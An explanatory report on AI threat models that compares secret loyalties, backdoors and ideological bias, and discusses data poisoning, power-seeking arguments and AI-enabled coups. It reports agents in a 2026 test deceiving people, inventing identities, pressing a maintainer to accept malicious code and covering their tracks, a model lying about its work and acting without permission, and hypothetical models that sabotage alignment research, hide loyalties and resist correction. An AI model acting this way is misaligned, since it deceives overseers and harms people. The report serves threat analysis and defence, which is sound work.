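# AI Systems That Seize Power for Someone Else, and Whether Backdoors or Ideological Bias Lead to Catastrophe

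## The claim and the kinds of compromised AI it compares

A compromised AI system is one whose behaviour somebody has secretly changed. The change might make the system worse at its work, slant its answers, make it respond harmfully to a code word, or turn it into a covert agent of a person, company or government. Some of these changes could conceivably end in disaster, while others would probably cause only expensive damage, and anyone deciding what to defend against first needs to know which are which.

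In *Why Securing AI Model Weights Isn't Enough*, Dave Banerjee (2026), a researcher at the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, ranks secret loyalties as the most severe long-term threat. A secret loyalty is a hidden disposition to advance the interests of a particular person, organisation or state, known as the principal. Banerjee gives three reasons for the ranking. The first is that the "causal chain to catastrophe is the clearest." An artificial general intelligence (AGI), a system that matches people across most intellectual work, might seize power for itself, and it might equally do so for someone else. Banerjee considers the chain less clear for basic backdoors and systematic ideological biases. The second reason is that scheming, in which an AI hides its real goals from its overseers to pursue them later, may be very hard to detect. The third is that a secretly loyal AI can pass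 its loyalty on to successor models that it helps to build.

The post gives its first reason in three sentences, and the reason is clear because it draws on an older worry about self-interested AI. A self-interested AI pursues goals of its own that nobody intended it to have (the term implies nothing about consciousness). *How do intentional secret loyalties differ from other schemer motivations?*, an essay on the same subject, raises the objection that secret loyalties are nothing new, since AI safety researchers have spent a decade on AI with hidden goals. The difference is that somebody gave the loyal AI its hidden goal on purpose. The steps from hidden goal to seized power look much the same in both cases, so any weakness in the argument about self-interested AI also applies to the argument about loyal AI.

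### What an attacker would tamper with

An AI model is a large collection of numbers, called weights, which training adjusts in two broad stages. In pre-training, the model learns to predict text in a huge body of writing and code, most of it scraped from the public internet. In post-training, the developer turns it into a usable assistant with smaller, mostly private datasets of examples of good answers and rewards for answers that human raters prefer. Models learn to refuse dangerous requests largely in post-training. A model without this safety training, or with it switched off, follows any instruction, and researchers call it a helpful-only model.

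A security tool can flag an altered line in an ordinary program, but a model's behaviour isn't written line by line, so it can't be checked that way. An attacker can change what a model learns by planting examples in its training data, a technique called data poisoning. Banerjee and Aarne (2026) point out in *AI Integrity* that this change may leave no obvious trace in the finished weights. Anybody can post poisoned text on the web and hope that it ends up in a pre-training dataset, but an outsider can't control whether it survives the filters or has the intended effect. Poisoning post-training data usually requires access inside the company, which also lets the attacker study the filters and write examples that get past them.

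Some ways of compromising a model don't involve its training data. Someone with access to the computers that serve the model could swap its weights for a poisoned copy. *Secretly loyal AIs*, an earlier post by Banerjee, lists hiding a loyalty clause in the system prompt, the standing instructions a model receives before a conversation begins, as another route. Downloaded components are also a risk. *Trained to betray* (Minnich, Eliahu and colleagues, 2026) describes how poisoned datasets and poisoned saved copies of models can lead coding agents to run an attacker's code.

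Security specialists sort their aims into confidentiality, integrity and availability. For AI, confidentiality means that nobody steals the weights or other secrets, and availability means that the service stays up. Integrity means that the model, its data and the machines that train and run it are free from secret or unauthorised changes. RAND's *Securing AI Model Weights* (2024) studies how to prevent theft. Banerjee's post, whose title is a response to RAND's, argues that integrity has no comparable framework. A company could prevent any theft of its weights and still release a model that an insider had poisoned months before.

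The public record gives the complaint some support. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) says there was no confirmed, publicly documented case of stolen model weights as of December 2025. There are at least two small public cases of tampering, both involving a security researcher who goes by Pliny the Liberator. In one, xAI trained its model Grok 4 on data from the social network X. Pliny had posted so many jailbreaks (prompts that defeat a model's safety rules) there that Grok 4 dropped its safeguards when it read "!Pliny". Banerjee treats this as an accident. In the other case, which Banerjee and Aarne report, Pliny placed text in public code repositories. The Chinese model DeepSeek R1 later learned from that text, and users could then get around the model's safeguards.

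The words "secret or unauthorised" in the definition of integrity cover two situations. A chief executive may have full authority to order a training run and still hide its purpose from everyone else. Banerjee and Aarne include executives among insider threats because senior leaders can often override security controls and pass off unusual access as a business need.

### Sabotage, subversion and three ways to subvert a model

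Banerjee and Aarne divide attacks on integrity into sabotage and subversion. Sabotage makes a model less intelligent, less able to act on its own, or more expensive to run. The nearest precedent Banerjee offers is Stuxnet, malware that destroyed Iranian centrifuges while showing their operators normal readings. Performance tests tend to reveal sabotage. Subversion leaves the model's abilities intact but makes the model use them for the attacker. All three kinds of compromised AI in Banerjee's comparison are forms of subversion.

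Systematic ideological bias is a consistent political slant across a model's answers, and it needs no trigger. Banerjee's example is a government whose employees all do their policy research and intelligence analysis with a model that subtly favours the Chinese Communist Party. Because the slant appears across topics, evaluators can find it by repeatedly asking the model politically sensitive questions, and Banerjee is "not that concerned" about such attacks. Banerjee and Aarne are slightly more concerned, noting that people disagree about what a neutral answer would be and that removing a bias is harder than finding it.

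A basic backdoor is a trained link between a trigger (a word, phrase or circumstance) and a harmful behaviour, both of which the attacker chooses in advance. For example, a military drone might work normally until its camera picks up a certain visual marker, and then fail to engage the target. Banerjee's longer example is set in late 2028, when AI coding agents write about 95% of new code at the top American technology companies. Chinese intelligence officers break into an AI company's systems, learn how its data filters work, and fill public code repositories with poisoned data that will pass the filters. An agent trained on this data adds subtle bugs whenever it detects signs of American software. Banks, defence contractors and government agencies install the code, and the attackers use the bugs to get into financial, military and industrial systems. The company discovers the tampering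 nine months later. By then nobody can tell which code is safe, and the country has to rewrite years of infrastructure.

This is the only chain of events that the post describes step by step, and it involves a backdoor, one of the two kinds of compromise whose path to catastrophe Banerjee calls less clear. The post has no equivalent story for a loyal AI. Banerjee also doubts the 2028 story, because a backdoor that fires on all American code would fire so often that someone would quite plausibly notice it in pre-release testing.

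An AI with a sophisticated secret loyalty would scheme for its principal across many situations and choose its own methods. *How much should we worry about secretly loyal AIs?* (Banerjee, 2026) gives the example of a model that detects that it is doing research on AI alignment (the work of making AI systems pursue the goals their developers intend). The model sabotages the research and makes sure that the next model inherits its loyalty. When Banerjee and Aarne wrote, they judged that models still lacked the situational awareness, intelligence and agency to scheme for an attacker, but thought they might acquire them in the near future.

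Two accounts of what separates a backdoor from a loyalty differ somewhat. *How Secret Loyalty Differs from Standard Backdoor Threats* (Joe Kwon, 2026) distinguishes them by what the attacker specifies, which is a behaviour for a backdoor and a goal for a loyalty. A model with a loyalty therefore has to work out who the principal is, what would help, and whether acting now is worth the risk of exposure. Banerjee and Aarne place the main difference in the model's capability. On their account, the same poisoned data might produce a simple bias in a weak model and strategic scheming in a strong one.

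The disagreement matters for forecasting. If Banerjee and Aarne are right, techniques that produce crude backdoors today could later produce loyalties with little extra effort from the attacker. Kwon expects a loyalty to need considerably more poisoned data than a backdoor because the model has more to learn. The additional data would give filters more chances to catch the poisoning. Kwon acknowledges that how much more data a loyalty would need is an open question.

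### When the behaviour switches on, and who chooses the action

*AIs with Secret Loyalties are a Serious but Addressable Threat* (Kwon et al., 2026) classifies secret loyalties along two axes. The first, activation breadth, runs from loyalties that activate only on a narrow trigger, such as a password, to those that lead the model to look for opportunities in every interaction. The second, action breadth, runs from a single act the attacker specified in advance to whatever the model judges best for the principal. The paper applies these axes only to secret loyalties, but the other kinds of compromised AI fit them fairly well.

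| Kind | When the behaviour switches on | What the model does | Example |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Basic backdoor | On a fixed trigger | One act, set in advance | Writes insecure code in any file that contains a certain variable name |
| Systematic ideological bias | Whenever politics comes up | One sort of act, set in advance | Tilts policy summaries towards one party |
| Loyalty, always active, limited action | Whenever a task would benefit the principal | One sort of act, set in advance | Helps with requests that it would normally refuse |
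| Loyalty, conditionally active | In particular circumstances | Whatever it judges useful | Sabotages alignment research and passes the loyalty on |
| Loyalty, always active, unlimited action | At any time | Whatever it judges useful and unlikely to be caught | Looks for openings in every task |

Banerjee worries most about the outer edges of the map, where all three loyalties in the table fall. One of them is always active but limited in what it does, which puts it close to systematic ideological bias, the kind that worries Banerjee least. Breadth alone therefore cannot explain the ranking. Ideological bias is easier to detect, because anyone who asks the model about politics can see it. A loyal model departs from normal behaviour only when its principal stands to gain, and an evaluator who has not guessed the principal may never test that situation. The loyal model can also do more damage,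 since helping the principal with something the safety rules forbid is more harmful than tilting a summary.

A model that becomes helpful-only when given a password fits the map less neatly. It has the narrow trigger of a backdoor and the wide range of action of a loyal model, but whoever holds the password chooses what it does. Banerjee treats it as a related case.

Researchers have studied only part of this area so far. In *Narrow Secret Loyalty Dodges Black-Box Audits*, Lamerton and Roger (2026) built the first model organisms of a narrow secret loyalty, at three model sizes. A model organism is a model that researchers deliberately give a flaw so that they can study it. Audits, which are structured attempts to find hidden goals or behaviours in a trained model, mostly failed to detect the loyalty when they used only these models' outputs.

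Behaviour that resembles loyalty can also appear without anyone intending it. In July 2025 Grok 4 consulted Elon Musk's published views before answering some politically sensitive questions, and xAI, Musk's company, said it had not intended this. An outside observer would struggle to tell such an accident from deliberate loyalty. "Secret loyalty" without qualification means the deliberate kind.

### Two assumptions

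Banerjee's concern rests on the assumptions that a developer or attacker can reliably train a chosen disposition into a model, and that it is difficult to prove the disposition is there. If both assumptions hold, an attacker could install a loyalty and be confident that nobody would find it. Banerjee calls them plausible but is fairly uncertain about them, and would like alignment researchers to be surveyed about them.

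The first assumption fails if the training teaches something other than what the attacker intended. *How much should we worry about secretly loyal AIs?* gives the example of an attacker who wants the model Claude to nudge conversations about Korea and sanctions towards North Korea's position and to behave normally otherwise. The training might instead produce a model that favours authoritarian governments everywhere, or one that is malicious in many kinds of settings. Either would be easy to spot, and the attacker would gain very little.

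The two assumptions are also in tension, because an attacker will usually want to check that the installation worked before relying on it, and a test that can confirm the loyalty for the attacker might also expose it to a defender. Banerjee concedes this in the follow-up. The attacker still has one advantage, which is knowing whom the AI is meant to be loyal to.

The follow-up also adds a third condition to the two assumptions. Besides being loyal and able to hide its loyalty, the AI must be capable enough, and deployed in the right places, to act on it. A model that only corrects spelling poses no threat, even if it hides its loyalty perfectly. Banerjee considers concealment the least certain of the three conditions.

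### What would make a chain clear

A causal chain is the ordered list of events that must all happen for a given cause to end in catastrophe. The chain is clear if somebody can name each event and explain why it would follow from the one before. A clear chain can still be unlikely. If it has five links, each with a 50% chance of following from the last, the whole chain has about a 3% chance of happening. A threat with many vague routes to disaster could be more probable than that, even if nobody can describe any one route well. So calling a threat's causal chain "less clear" doesn't mean the threat is impossible or harmless. Banerjee writes that basic backdoors become much more frightening if AGI is close.

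Catastrophe here means a lasting, illegitimate seizure of power over a major state or the world, or harm on a comparable scale. The first half of the definition covers the scenario in Forethought's *AI-enabled coups*, in which a small group uses AI to take power. The second half covers backdoors and biases that cause harm on that scale without anyone taking power, such as a backdoor that leads to a pandemic. The 2028 story, as Banerjee tells it, probably would not count, because it ends with an enormous repair bill and a larger market share for Chinese technology companies.

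To compare the chains, we can ask the same four questions about every link: who has to act, what the AI must be able to do, what would reveal the tampering at that point, and whether discovery would end the harm. On the first question, Banerjee and Aarne name states, insiders, AI systems that already have unintended goals, and terrorist groups as the main candidates, with states the most likely.

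In the 2028 story, intelligence officers have to break into the company and get poisoned data past its filters. The coding agent has to recognise American software and write bugs that pass for ordinary mistakes. Testing before release could reveal the plan if the testers happened to use American code and noticed the extra bugs. If someone discovered the plan after release, the company could withdraw the agent, but nine months of suspect code would still be running in banks and government agencies.

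## How an AI could seize power for itself

Banerjee's case for ranking secret loyalties first depends on an older argument that an AI might seize power for itself. Joe Carlsmith's *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?* (2021) divides that argument into six premises and assigns a probability to each. He wrote it at Open Philanthropy, a foundation that funds work on risks from AI.

The premises concern what Carlsmith calls APS systems, for advanced, planning and strategically aware. An APS system outperforms the best people at some task that brings real power, such as scientific research, hacking, military strategy or persuasion. It also makes plans and carries them out, and understands the world well enough to predict what it would gain from having power over people. Each probability below assumes that the premises above it are true, so multiplying them gives the probability that all the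 premises are true.

| Premise (by 2070) | Probability | Running product |
| --- | --- | --- |
| People can build APS systems at an affordable cost | 65% | 65% |
| There are strong incentives to build them | 80% | 52% |
| APS systems that never seek power in unintended ways are much harder to build than ones that would, but that still look attractive to deploy | 40% | 21% |
| Some deployed systems seek power in unintended ways and do more than $1 trillion of damage | 65% | 14% |
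| This grows until nearly all of humanity has permanently lost power | 40% | 5.4% |
| That loss is an existential catastrophe | 95% | 5.1% |

Carlsmith defines an existential catastrophe as an event that drastically reduces the value of the futures open to human civilisation. This is a stricter standard than a lasting seizure of power over one major state, so the 5% estimate doesn't cover every outcome that this report counts as a catastrophe. The estimate also excludes cases in which AI gives power to the wrong people, which would include cases of secretly loyal AI.

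Carlsmith doesn't put much trust in the figure. Using low and high values for the premises gave totals from about 1% to 40%, and the central estimate varied between 1% and 10% depending on Carlsmith's mood. In May 2022 Carlsmith raised the total to more than 10%.

The first two premises look more likely now than they did in 2021. Fortune (2026) reported in September that OpenAI's new model Astra had reached the company's "critical" threshold for cybersecurity, meaning it can find and exploit unknown security flaws without human help. Hacking is one of the skills on Carlsmith's list, and AI companies clearly want to build systems that plan and act. If the first two premises were certain and the other numbers stayed the same, the total probability would be about 10%. Most of the remaining doubt is about what goals these systems will have, whether people will deploy the dangerous ones, and whether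 people could regain control afterwards.

Carlsmith had reasons to doubt each point. Training hard against visible power-seeking might remove much of it, and ordinary testing should catch many of the remaining problems. But a company might overrate its control over a profitable system, or release it because less careful competitors are releasing theirs. Carlsmith also expected smaller failures to come first and serve as warnings. Even a trillion dollars of damage, roughly six Hurricane Katrinas, would be far less severe than humans losing control.

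### Why power would help with almost any goal

Carlsmith's argument needs a reason why an AI would want power. The usual reason comes from two theses that the philosopher Nick Bostrom (2012) defended. The orthogonality thesis holds that almost any level of intelligence can go with almost any goal, so high intelligence alone is no reason to expect an AI to want good things. The instrumental convergence thesis holds that intelligent agents with very different final goals will pursue similar intermediate ones.

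Suppose an AI wants only to calculate as many digits of pi as possible. It would calculate fewer digits if people switched it off or retrained it to want something else, so it has a reason to prevent both. It also has a reason to get more computers and the money to buy them. People control its off switch, its computers and its training, so it has a reason to take that control from them, even though it has nothing against them. The same reasoning applies to many other goals that an agent can always pursue further.

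Alexander Turner and colleagues tried in 2021 to prove a version of this mathematically. Thorstad (2026), in *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking*, explains their model with a small virtual world in which an agent can enter a room on the left, enter a room on the right, or shut down. Each room has several states that the agent can move between, while shutdown is a single state that it can never leave. Turner and colleagues define the power of a state *s* as

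Power(*s*) = ((1 − γ)/γ) × E[V\*(*s*) − R(*s*)]

Here R(*s*) is the reward for being in state *s*, and V\*(*s*) is the most reward the agent can collect from there on. E is the average over all the reward functions the agent might have, and γ is a number between 0 and 1 that sets how much later rewards count. So a state has a lot of power if an agent starting there could do well at many different goals.

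The proof works by shuffling rewards among the states. Suppose an agent values shutdown at 3 and nothing else at more than 2, so it shuts itself down. If we swap the 3 with the value of a state in the right-hand room, the agent will go right. There are more states in the rooms than in shutdown, so more of the shuffles lead into a room. Turner and colleagues prove more generally that if the futures open from one state include a relabelled copy of all those open from another, the state with more options has at least as much power under most shuffles. They conjecture that agents which care about the distant future will therefore tend to accumulate resources at other agents' expense.

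### Why useful power might not lead to catastrophe

Critics mostly accept that power is useful. Thorstad objects that the argument needs the much stronger claim that many AI systems would pursue power so far that humanity permanently lost its own. Money would help Thorstad with many goals, but Thorstad wouldn't rob a bank even if escape were certain, because other people's welfare and the rule of law matter too. Cappelen, Goldstein and Hawthorne similarly argue that a country can want power without wanting to obliterate every competitor, since it may care at least modestly about people elsewhere.

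Pursuing power also takes time and may fail. Gallow observes in *Instrumental Divergence* that a billion dollars would be useful, but trying to get it would take up most of a life and probably fail. If an AI's only goal is to deliver a quart of milk as soon as possible, hoarding resources would just delay the milk.

Gallow then works out what a perfectly rational AI would do if its desires were drawn at random from all possible desires. Between any two actions, it is equally likely to prefer either. With three or more, it has three slight biases. The first is towards actions that leave less to chance. An action with a definite outcome will often be very good or very bad by the AI's standards, while an uncertain action averages over many outcomes and so is less often the best. In Gallow's illustration, three actions that differ in how much they leave to chance have a 38%, 33% and 29% chance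 of being chosen. The other two biases are towards keeping its present desires and towards having more choices later. Gallow finds no general bias towards survival, self-improvement or acquiring resources.

Even the bias towards keeping one's desires is disputed. Helena Ward, Jen Semler and a co-author argue in *A Timing Problem for Instrumental Convergence* that instrumental rationality doesn't require an agent to preserve its goals. Sharadin asks in *Promotionalism, Orthogonality, and Instrumental Convergence* for an account of what it means for an action to "promote" a goal at all.

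Turner's theorem doesn't answer these objections. An agent acts on the values it has, and shuffled versions of those values are little guide to what it will do. Thorstad illustrates the problem by replacing the single shutdown state with "Dreamland", a large network of harmless states, such as counting sheep, that the agent can never leave. Dreamland has more options than either room, so by the theorem most shuffles now favour going there. A defender could reply that a clever agent would notice that all of Dreamland amounts to being shut down. If so, counting states is a poor way to predict what a clever agent would do, and the original result loses its force too.

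The best reply, Tarsney's *Will artificial agents pursue power by default?* (2025), concedes part of this objection. It concludes that the convergence thesis contains some truth but may predict little, because often nobody can say which of an agent's options gives it more power without knowing its goals. The thesis predicts more about agents with a good chance of absolute or near-absolute power, which are the agents Carlsmith's chain is about. Some people add that acquiring power would have only minor drawbacks for a superintelligent AI. Gallow objects that a drawback is just something the AI doesn't want, so this claim already assumes something about its desires.

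These objections seem to succeed against the claim that catastrophe is the default for any sufficiently intelligent AI. They do less damage to a narrower worry. Nobody builds an AI by drawing its desires at random. Companies train agents to finish long and difficult tasks, and resources help with many of those. Whether training produces goals that would justify taking over a country, or the world, is an empirical question that neither Turner's theorem nor Gallow's can settle. (A principal who already wants to rule a country could supply such a goal directly.)

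### How an unintended goal could arise and stay hidden

Developers can reward the wrong thing during training, which researchers call reward misspecification. Thorstad describes an agent whose reward depended on how few unwatered tomatoes it could see. It put a bucket over its head and stopped watering. An agent can also learn a goal that fits the training environment but fails elsewhere, a problem known as goal misgeneralisation. One agent learned to open chests with keys in an environment where keys were scarce enough to be worth collecting. When researchers moved it to an environment full of keys, it collected keys and ignored the chests.

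Thorstad doubts that such mistakes will grow into catastrophic ones. The agents in these examples were very simple, whereas a language model has learned from text on nearly every subject and can explain why collecting useless keys is silly. Thorstad told GPT-4o, an older OpenAI model, to imagine being a superintelligent computer whose only goal was to cure cancer as fast as possible, then asked whether it would give every living person tumours to speed up the research. It refused and gave sensible moral reasons.

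The test is good evidence that the model understands the moral problem. It is weaker evidence about what an agent would do in a difficult task with many steps and real tools. It also can't rule out a hidden goal, since a scheming model would give the same answer.

An AI with an unintended goal wouldn't necessarily hide it. Carlsmith thinks pretending to be aligned makes sense only under certain conditions. The AI has to care about what happens after the current task, being deployed has to give it enough of what it wants, and its deception has to go undetected. If those conditions hold, behaving well lets the AI get through testing with its goal intact. It may keep behaving well long after deployment, because openly seeking power would still risk detection and correction. It could wait for its chances to improve, for example until other misbehaving AI systems had thrown society into disorder.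 Carlsmith is unsure how common such deception would be, particularly since developers would be looking for it.

A patient AI might be able to seize power without ever being released to the public. Stix, Pistillo and colleagues (2025) point out in *AI Behind Closed Doors* that AI companies will use their most advanced systems internally first. Skilled AI researchers are scarce, so companies have a strong incentive to have AI do the research. A scheming AI could then gain access to resources through its assigned research, and it might even replace some of the people who were supposed to check it. Outsiders would know very little about this, because companies publish little about how they use their own systems.

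### What AI agents did in 2026

A case of sustained deception occurred outside a laboratory in the summer of 2026. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body, tests advanced models' abilities, including hacking. According to AISI's *Incident Report* (2026), its staff set agents a cybersecurity challenge 122 times in July, using seven models and two simulated networks. They allowed internet access and switched off the developers' filters against hacking to measure the models' full abilities.

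In ten of the runs, an agent took unauthorised action against real people or organisations. AISI counted 19 such actions. Anthropic's Mythos 5 took 17 of them, spread over nine of its 43 runs (about a fifth), and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol took the other two in a single run.

In the most serious case, an agent tried to get malicious code into a public open-source project. It researched the project's maintainers, invented several identities, and used them to press a maintainer to approve the code. When somebody challenged it in public, it edited its earlier activity to look harmless and considered coming back under a new name. The maintainer refused the code. An agent also left public messages offering to work with other agents on the same challenge, and later agents found and used the accounts it had left behind. AISI found no evidence of real-world harm, but it said that several cases had come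 close to causing harm and that preventing it had depended on people being vigilant.

This behavior has some mundane explanations. In several runs, a faulty prompt led the agent to believe that it couldn't solve the challenge without going beyond the intended task. AISI hadn't told the agents to leave real people alone, because it hadn't been clear that models with alignment training needed to be told. AISI also isn't certain when the agent understood that it was acting in the real world. But agents sometimes behaved this way even when they had all the instructions they needed to solve the challenge properly.

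Researchers disagreed about how to interpret the incident. Stokel-Walker's *Anthropic and OpenAI AI agents showed signs of deception during safety tests* quotes Melanie Mitchell, a professor at the Santa Fe Institute, who said, "You ask an AI system to hack, and it hacks." Mitchell worries more about people who deliberately give capable agents the tools to cause harm, and thinks that talk of AI "going rogue" hides the human decisions behind the incident. Marius Hobbhahn, who runs Apollo Research, which studies scheming, was more alarmed. Hobbhahn said that the companies have a financial incentive worth billions of dollars to stop their models from behaving like this, and still can't.

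AISI's agents were pursuing a task AISI had set, so the incident doesn't show an AI with a goal of its own. It does show that agents will sometimes deceive people to reach a goal, despite training meant to prevent it. But if companies struggle to control what their models are disposed to do, as Hobbhahn argues, an attacker who wants to install one precise disposition may struggle too.

In the same summer as AISI's incident, GPT-5.6 Sol and an unreleased OpenAI model were involved in a breach of Hugging Face, which hosts AI models and datasets. Fortune reported that OpenAI has since deactivated the unreleased model.

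Then, on September 28, OpenAI cancelled the planned October release of a model called GPT-6.1 Astra. The company confirmed that the model "didn't quite meet the bar" for safety (Ray, 2026, *OpenAI Shelves Newest AI Model After It 'Didn’t Quite Meet the Bar'*). Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, told the Wall Street Journal that the model had become worse than its predecessor in two respects (Zeff, 2026, *OpenAI Scraps Release of New AI Model Over Safety Concerns*). It wasn't always honest with users about what it had or hadn't done. It also continued tasks without asking permission, and sometimes turned to outside tools and services even when that might be unsafe.

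OpenAI had said that GPT-6 Astra was better than GPT-5.6 Sol at staying within its authorised scope. So alignment can improve in one version and worsen in the next, even at a company that measures it. The cancellation also counts in favour of testing, because OpenAI found the problem and acted on it before release. But these lies were presumably easy to catch. A model that lied only when it expected not to be caught would do better on the same tests.

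GPT-6.1 Astra's failures and those of AISI's agents occurred during tasks that people had assigned, which limits how far they support Carlsmith's chain. Neither case shows a model forming a lasting goal that nobody gave it and hiding that goal through testing to take power later. Current models have been caught deceiving people to finish an assigned job, which is at least as relevant to an AI that serves a principal as to one that serves itself.

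### Who has to act, and what could stop it

The four questions that apply to a tampered model also apply here, except that there may be no tampering to reveal. Someone has to notice the unintended goal or the behaviour that follows from it.

| Link | Who has to act | What the AI must be able to do | What could reveal the problem | Would discovery end the harm? |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Training produces an unintended goal that great power would serve | A developer, by mistake | Keep the goal across many situations | Odd behaviour in unfamiliar tests | Yes, if the developer retrains or scraps the model |
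| The AI hides the goal until people rely on it | Staff who approve its release or internal use | Recognise tests and care about what comes after them | A slip during testing, or an audit | Yes, if the company holds the model back |
| It gains money, computers or access | Staff and customers who give it work | Plan over long periods, hack or persuade | Security monitoring, or a suspicious person | Often, while people can still isolate it |
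| It seeks power on a large scale | The AI, perhaps as many copies | Outmanoeuvre companies and governments | The damage itself | Only if enough people respond together |
| Its power becomes permanent | Nobody manages to reverse it | Survive attempts to remove it | Probably everyone knows by now | No |

No human has to want the catastrophe at any point, so the chain needs no spy, insider or poisoned data and is easier to start than an attack. But the top row is the hardest to establish, because the AI has to acquire a dangerous goal by accident. The goals that AIs are known to have acquired this way have been much less ambitious than taking over the world.

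Discovering unauthorised behaviour is most useful early on. After AISI's security team received an alert about unusual data leaving a test system, staff stopped every run and isolated the machines within an hour, but the unauthorised behaviour had begun three days earlier. An AI that had worked inside a company for months might have left much more to find.

Later on, people may know about the problem and still be unable to stop it. Carlsmith notes that safer systems may cost more or perform worse, so the companies and countries that respond carefully could fall behind those that don't. An AI might also have made so many copies of itself that nobody could delete them all without shutting down the internet or destroying every existing computer. People might then have to share power with it, and an AI with long-term goals would still have a reason to take the rest.

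## How an AI could seize power for someone else

Everyone who has taken over a country has needed other people's help. In the April 2025 report *AI-enabled coups*, written for the research institute Forethought, Tom Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar argued that advanced AI could remove this need. A very small group, or even one person, could then seize power, including in an established democracy.

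### Why coups have needed so many people

In the AXRP podcast episode *Tom Davidson on AI-enabled Coups*, Davidson describes two kinds of coup. In a military coup, officers order troops to seize important buildings and then announce that they are in charge. In an executive coup, a head of state removes the checks on that office one by one, for example by filling the courts and the legislature with loyalists. Davidson's main example is Venezuela, a fairly healthy democracy in the mid-twentieth century that most observers considered authoritarian by 2020.

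A military coup can succeed with a small part of the army. Davidson, drawing on Naunihal Singh's book *Seizing Power*, explains that soldiers don't want to kill their compatriots or end up on the losing side, so each tries to guess whom the others will support. The plotters therefore try to make their victory look certain. They might capture a radio station and announce that the generals are with them, or call the generals to a meeting, tell them that everyone has already agreed, and count on nobody objecting. A tenth of the army could win this way even if most of the rest preferred the old government, because it would be dangerous for soldiers to ask one another what they really thought.

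The plotters still need that tenth, and they need many more people afterwards. In Ghana, military rulers gave up power after dissatisfaction spread through a society whose cooperation they depended on. A leader attempting an executive coup needs officials who will carry out orders, and those officials usually want a justification they can believe in. In mature democracies, soldiers expect one another to uphold the constitution, which helps explain why military coups are so rare there.

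AI could replace the people whose help someone would otherwise need to seize and keep power. Robots could do the work of soldiers, and AI systems could watch the population without the qualms human officials might have. A general strike would achieve little if AI could do the strikers' jobs. Forethought estimates that by 2030 an AI company could probably afford to run millions or billions of copies of a system as efficient as the human brain, each working day and night. The new ruler could eventually use AI to replace even the people who had helped with the coup.

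Davidson thinks a plotter could seize power with only part of the army automated and only some of the machines loyal. If 10% of the military's AI systems served the plotter and the other 90% did nothing during a constitutional crisis, the 10% would be enough. But a lot depends on the 90% doing nothing. Small groups of plotters have relied on soldiers hesitating because they are afraid and don't know what their colleagues will do. Machines would hesitate only if their training or orders led them to, so automation could remove this advantage. Systems trained to defend the lawful government might resist immediately, and they could coordinate faster than frightened officers.

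### Three routes to a coup

Forethought's authors describe three ways in which a small group could get AI to do this work.

The first way is through AI that is openly loyal to a leader. Suppose an army buys robots that must obey both the law and the head of state, but nobody specifies which comes first if they conflict. Some of the robots may then follow an illegal order. Or suppose a company replaces its engineers with AI that will follow any legal instruction. If no law forbids giving the next model a secret loyalty, the AI engineers will do so if told to.

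The second is AI that is secretly loyal to a person or group. The paper ranks executives at a leading AI company as the most likely to have that loyalty, ahead of government officials, senior employees and foreign states.

The third is exclusive access to AI that is much better than anyone else's at hacking, political strategy or weapons design. With such a system, a president could hack the army's robots, or win elections and find legal ways to dismantle the courts. A chief executive with enough automated factories could build an army of small drones before the government noticed.

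The routes can also be combined. A chief executive whose AI workers are openly loyal can order them to make the next generation secretly loyal. If that company's AI is far ahead of everyone else's, outside auditors may be unable to find what the workers did. A secretly loyal model could then do its best work only for its principal and underperform for the principal's opponents.

Only a secret loyalty requires a hidden disposition in the model. A company could protect its training data perfectly, and its chief executive could still keep the best model for private use. Published estimates of how likely people are to take power with AI usually cover these other routes too, so we can't use them as estimates of how likely a takeover by secretly loyal AI is.

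Davidson has set the danger of a coup beside the danger of AI taking over for itself, in three steps each.

| Step | AI takes power for itself | AI takes power for a small group |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | People develop superhuman AI | People develop superhuman AI |
| 2 | The AI has the wrong goals and seeks power | A small group controls the AI |
| 3 | The AI seizes power for itself | The AI seizes power for the group |

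The two paths differ almost entirely in the second step, which supports Banerjee's claim that the path from a loyal AI to catastrophe is about as clear as the path from a self-interested one. Davidson adds that people who study AI takeover could make their scenarios more concrete by working through coups in detail, since much has been written about how coups happen and the weaknesses of particular institutions. But summarizing a path in three steps can make it look simpler than it is. For a secret loyalty, "a small group controls the AI" requires that somebody installed the loyalty, that it worked as intended, and that nobody found it.

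### How a loyalty could spread from model to model

Davidson traced the secret-loyalty route more closely in Forethought's *ML research directions for preventing catastrophic data poisoning* (2026), a research note from January. It begins when AI takes over nearly all of a company's AI research. One of the models doing the research is secretly loyal, and it tampers with development so that later models have the same loyalty. In time every superintelligent system the company has serves the same principal, and those systems seize power. (The note also describes two attacks that depend on a password, which have more in common with backdoors.)

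Davidson believes these attacks become potentially catastrophic once AI is as good as human experts at AI research. Until then, people still choose much of the training data, write some of the code and look at the results. A model would have to get its changes past them to shape its successor.

A loyal model working as a researcher could pass its loyalty to the next model by adding examples to the post-training data or weakening the tests meant to detect that loyalty. The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, mentions a subtler method called subliminal learning. In experiments, a "student" model trained on data that a "teacher" model had produced picked up some of the teacher's preferences, even though the data seemed unrelated to them. A person reading the data would see nothing wrong. But the effect requires both models to start from the same base model, so a company that pre-trained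 its next model from scratch might prevent the transmission without knowing it.

The loyalty also has to survive later training. In Banerjee's follow-up post on secretly loyal AIs, an attacker installs a loyalty in the ninth month of a year-long training run, and the remaining three months of ordinary training might erase it. The attacker therefore also has to make the model resist correction, for instance by having it pretend that the loyalty is gone when it suspects that evaluators are trying to remove it. Waiting until the end of training wouldn't avoid the problem, because companies continue to train their models after releasing them.

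The loyalty could be lost each time an older model tries to pass it to a newer one. If each transfer had a 90% chance of working, five in a row would have about a 59% chance. A failed transfer might not end the scheme, since the older model could try again, but each attempt would give the company another chance to notice.

The January note says little about how the company's loyal systems would seize power, and refers readers to other scenarios. *AI-enabled coups* describes a takeover through the military. Armies would test AI weapons carefully before buying them, but by then loyal AI might have designed both the weapons and their software, and the company that built them might be the only organisation skilled enough to check them. In Forethought's fictional example, Dr Reeves runs a centralised American AI project and replaces its researchers with AI that answers only to Reeves. Each generation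 of AI passes this secret loyalty to the next, until the army's drones, tanks and communication networks all have it. When Reeves disagrees with the president over a foreign conflict, combat robots surround the White House.

### What the AI must be able to do

Banerjee lists three conditions for a catastrophic loyalty: the AI has the loyalty its principal intended, it can hide that loyalty, and it has the ability and access to act on it.

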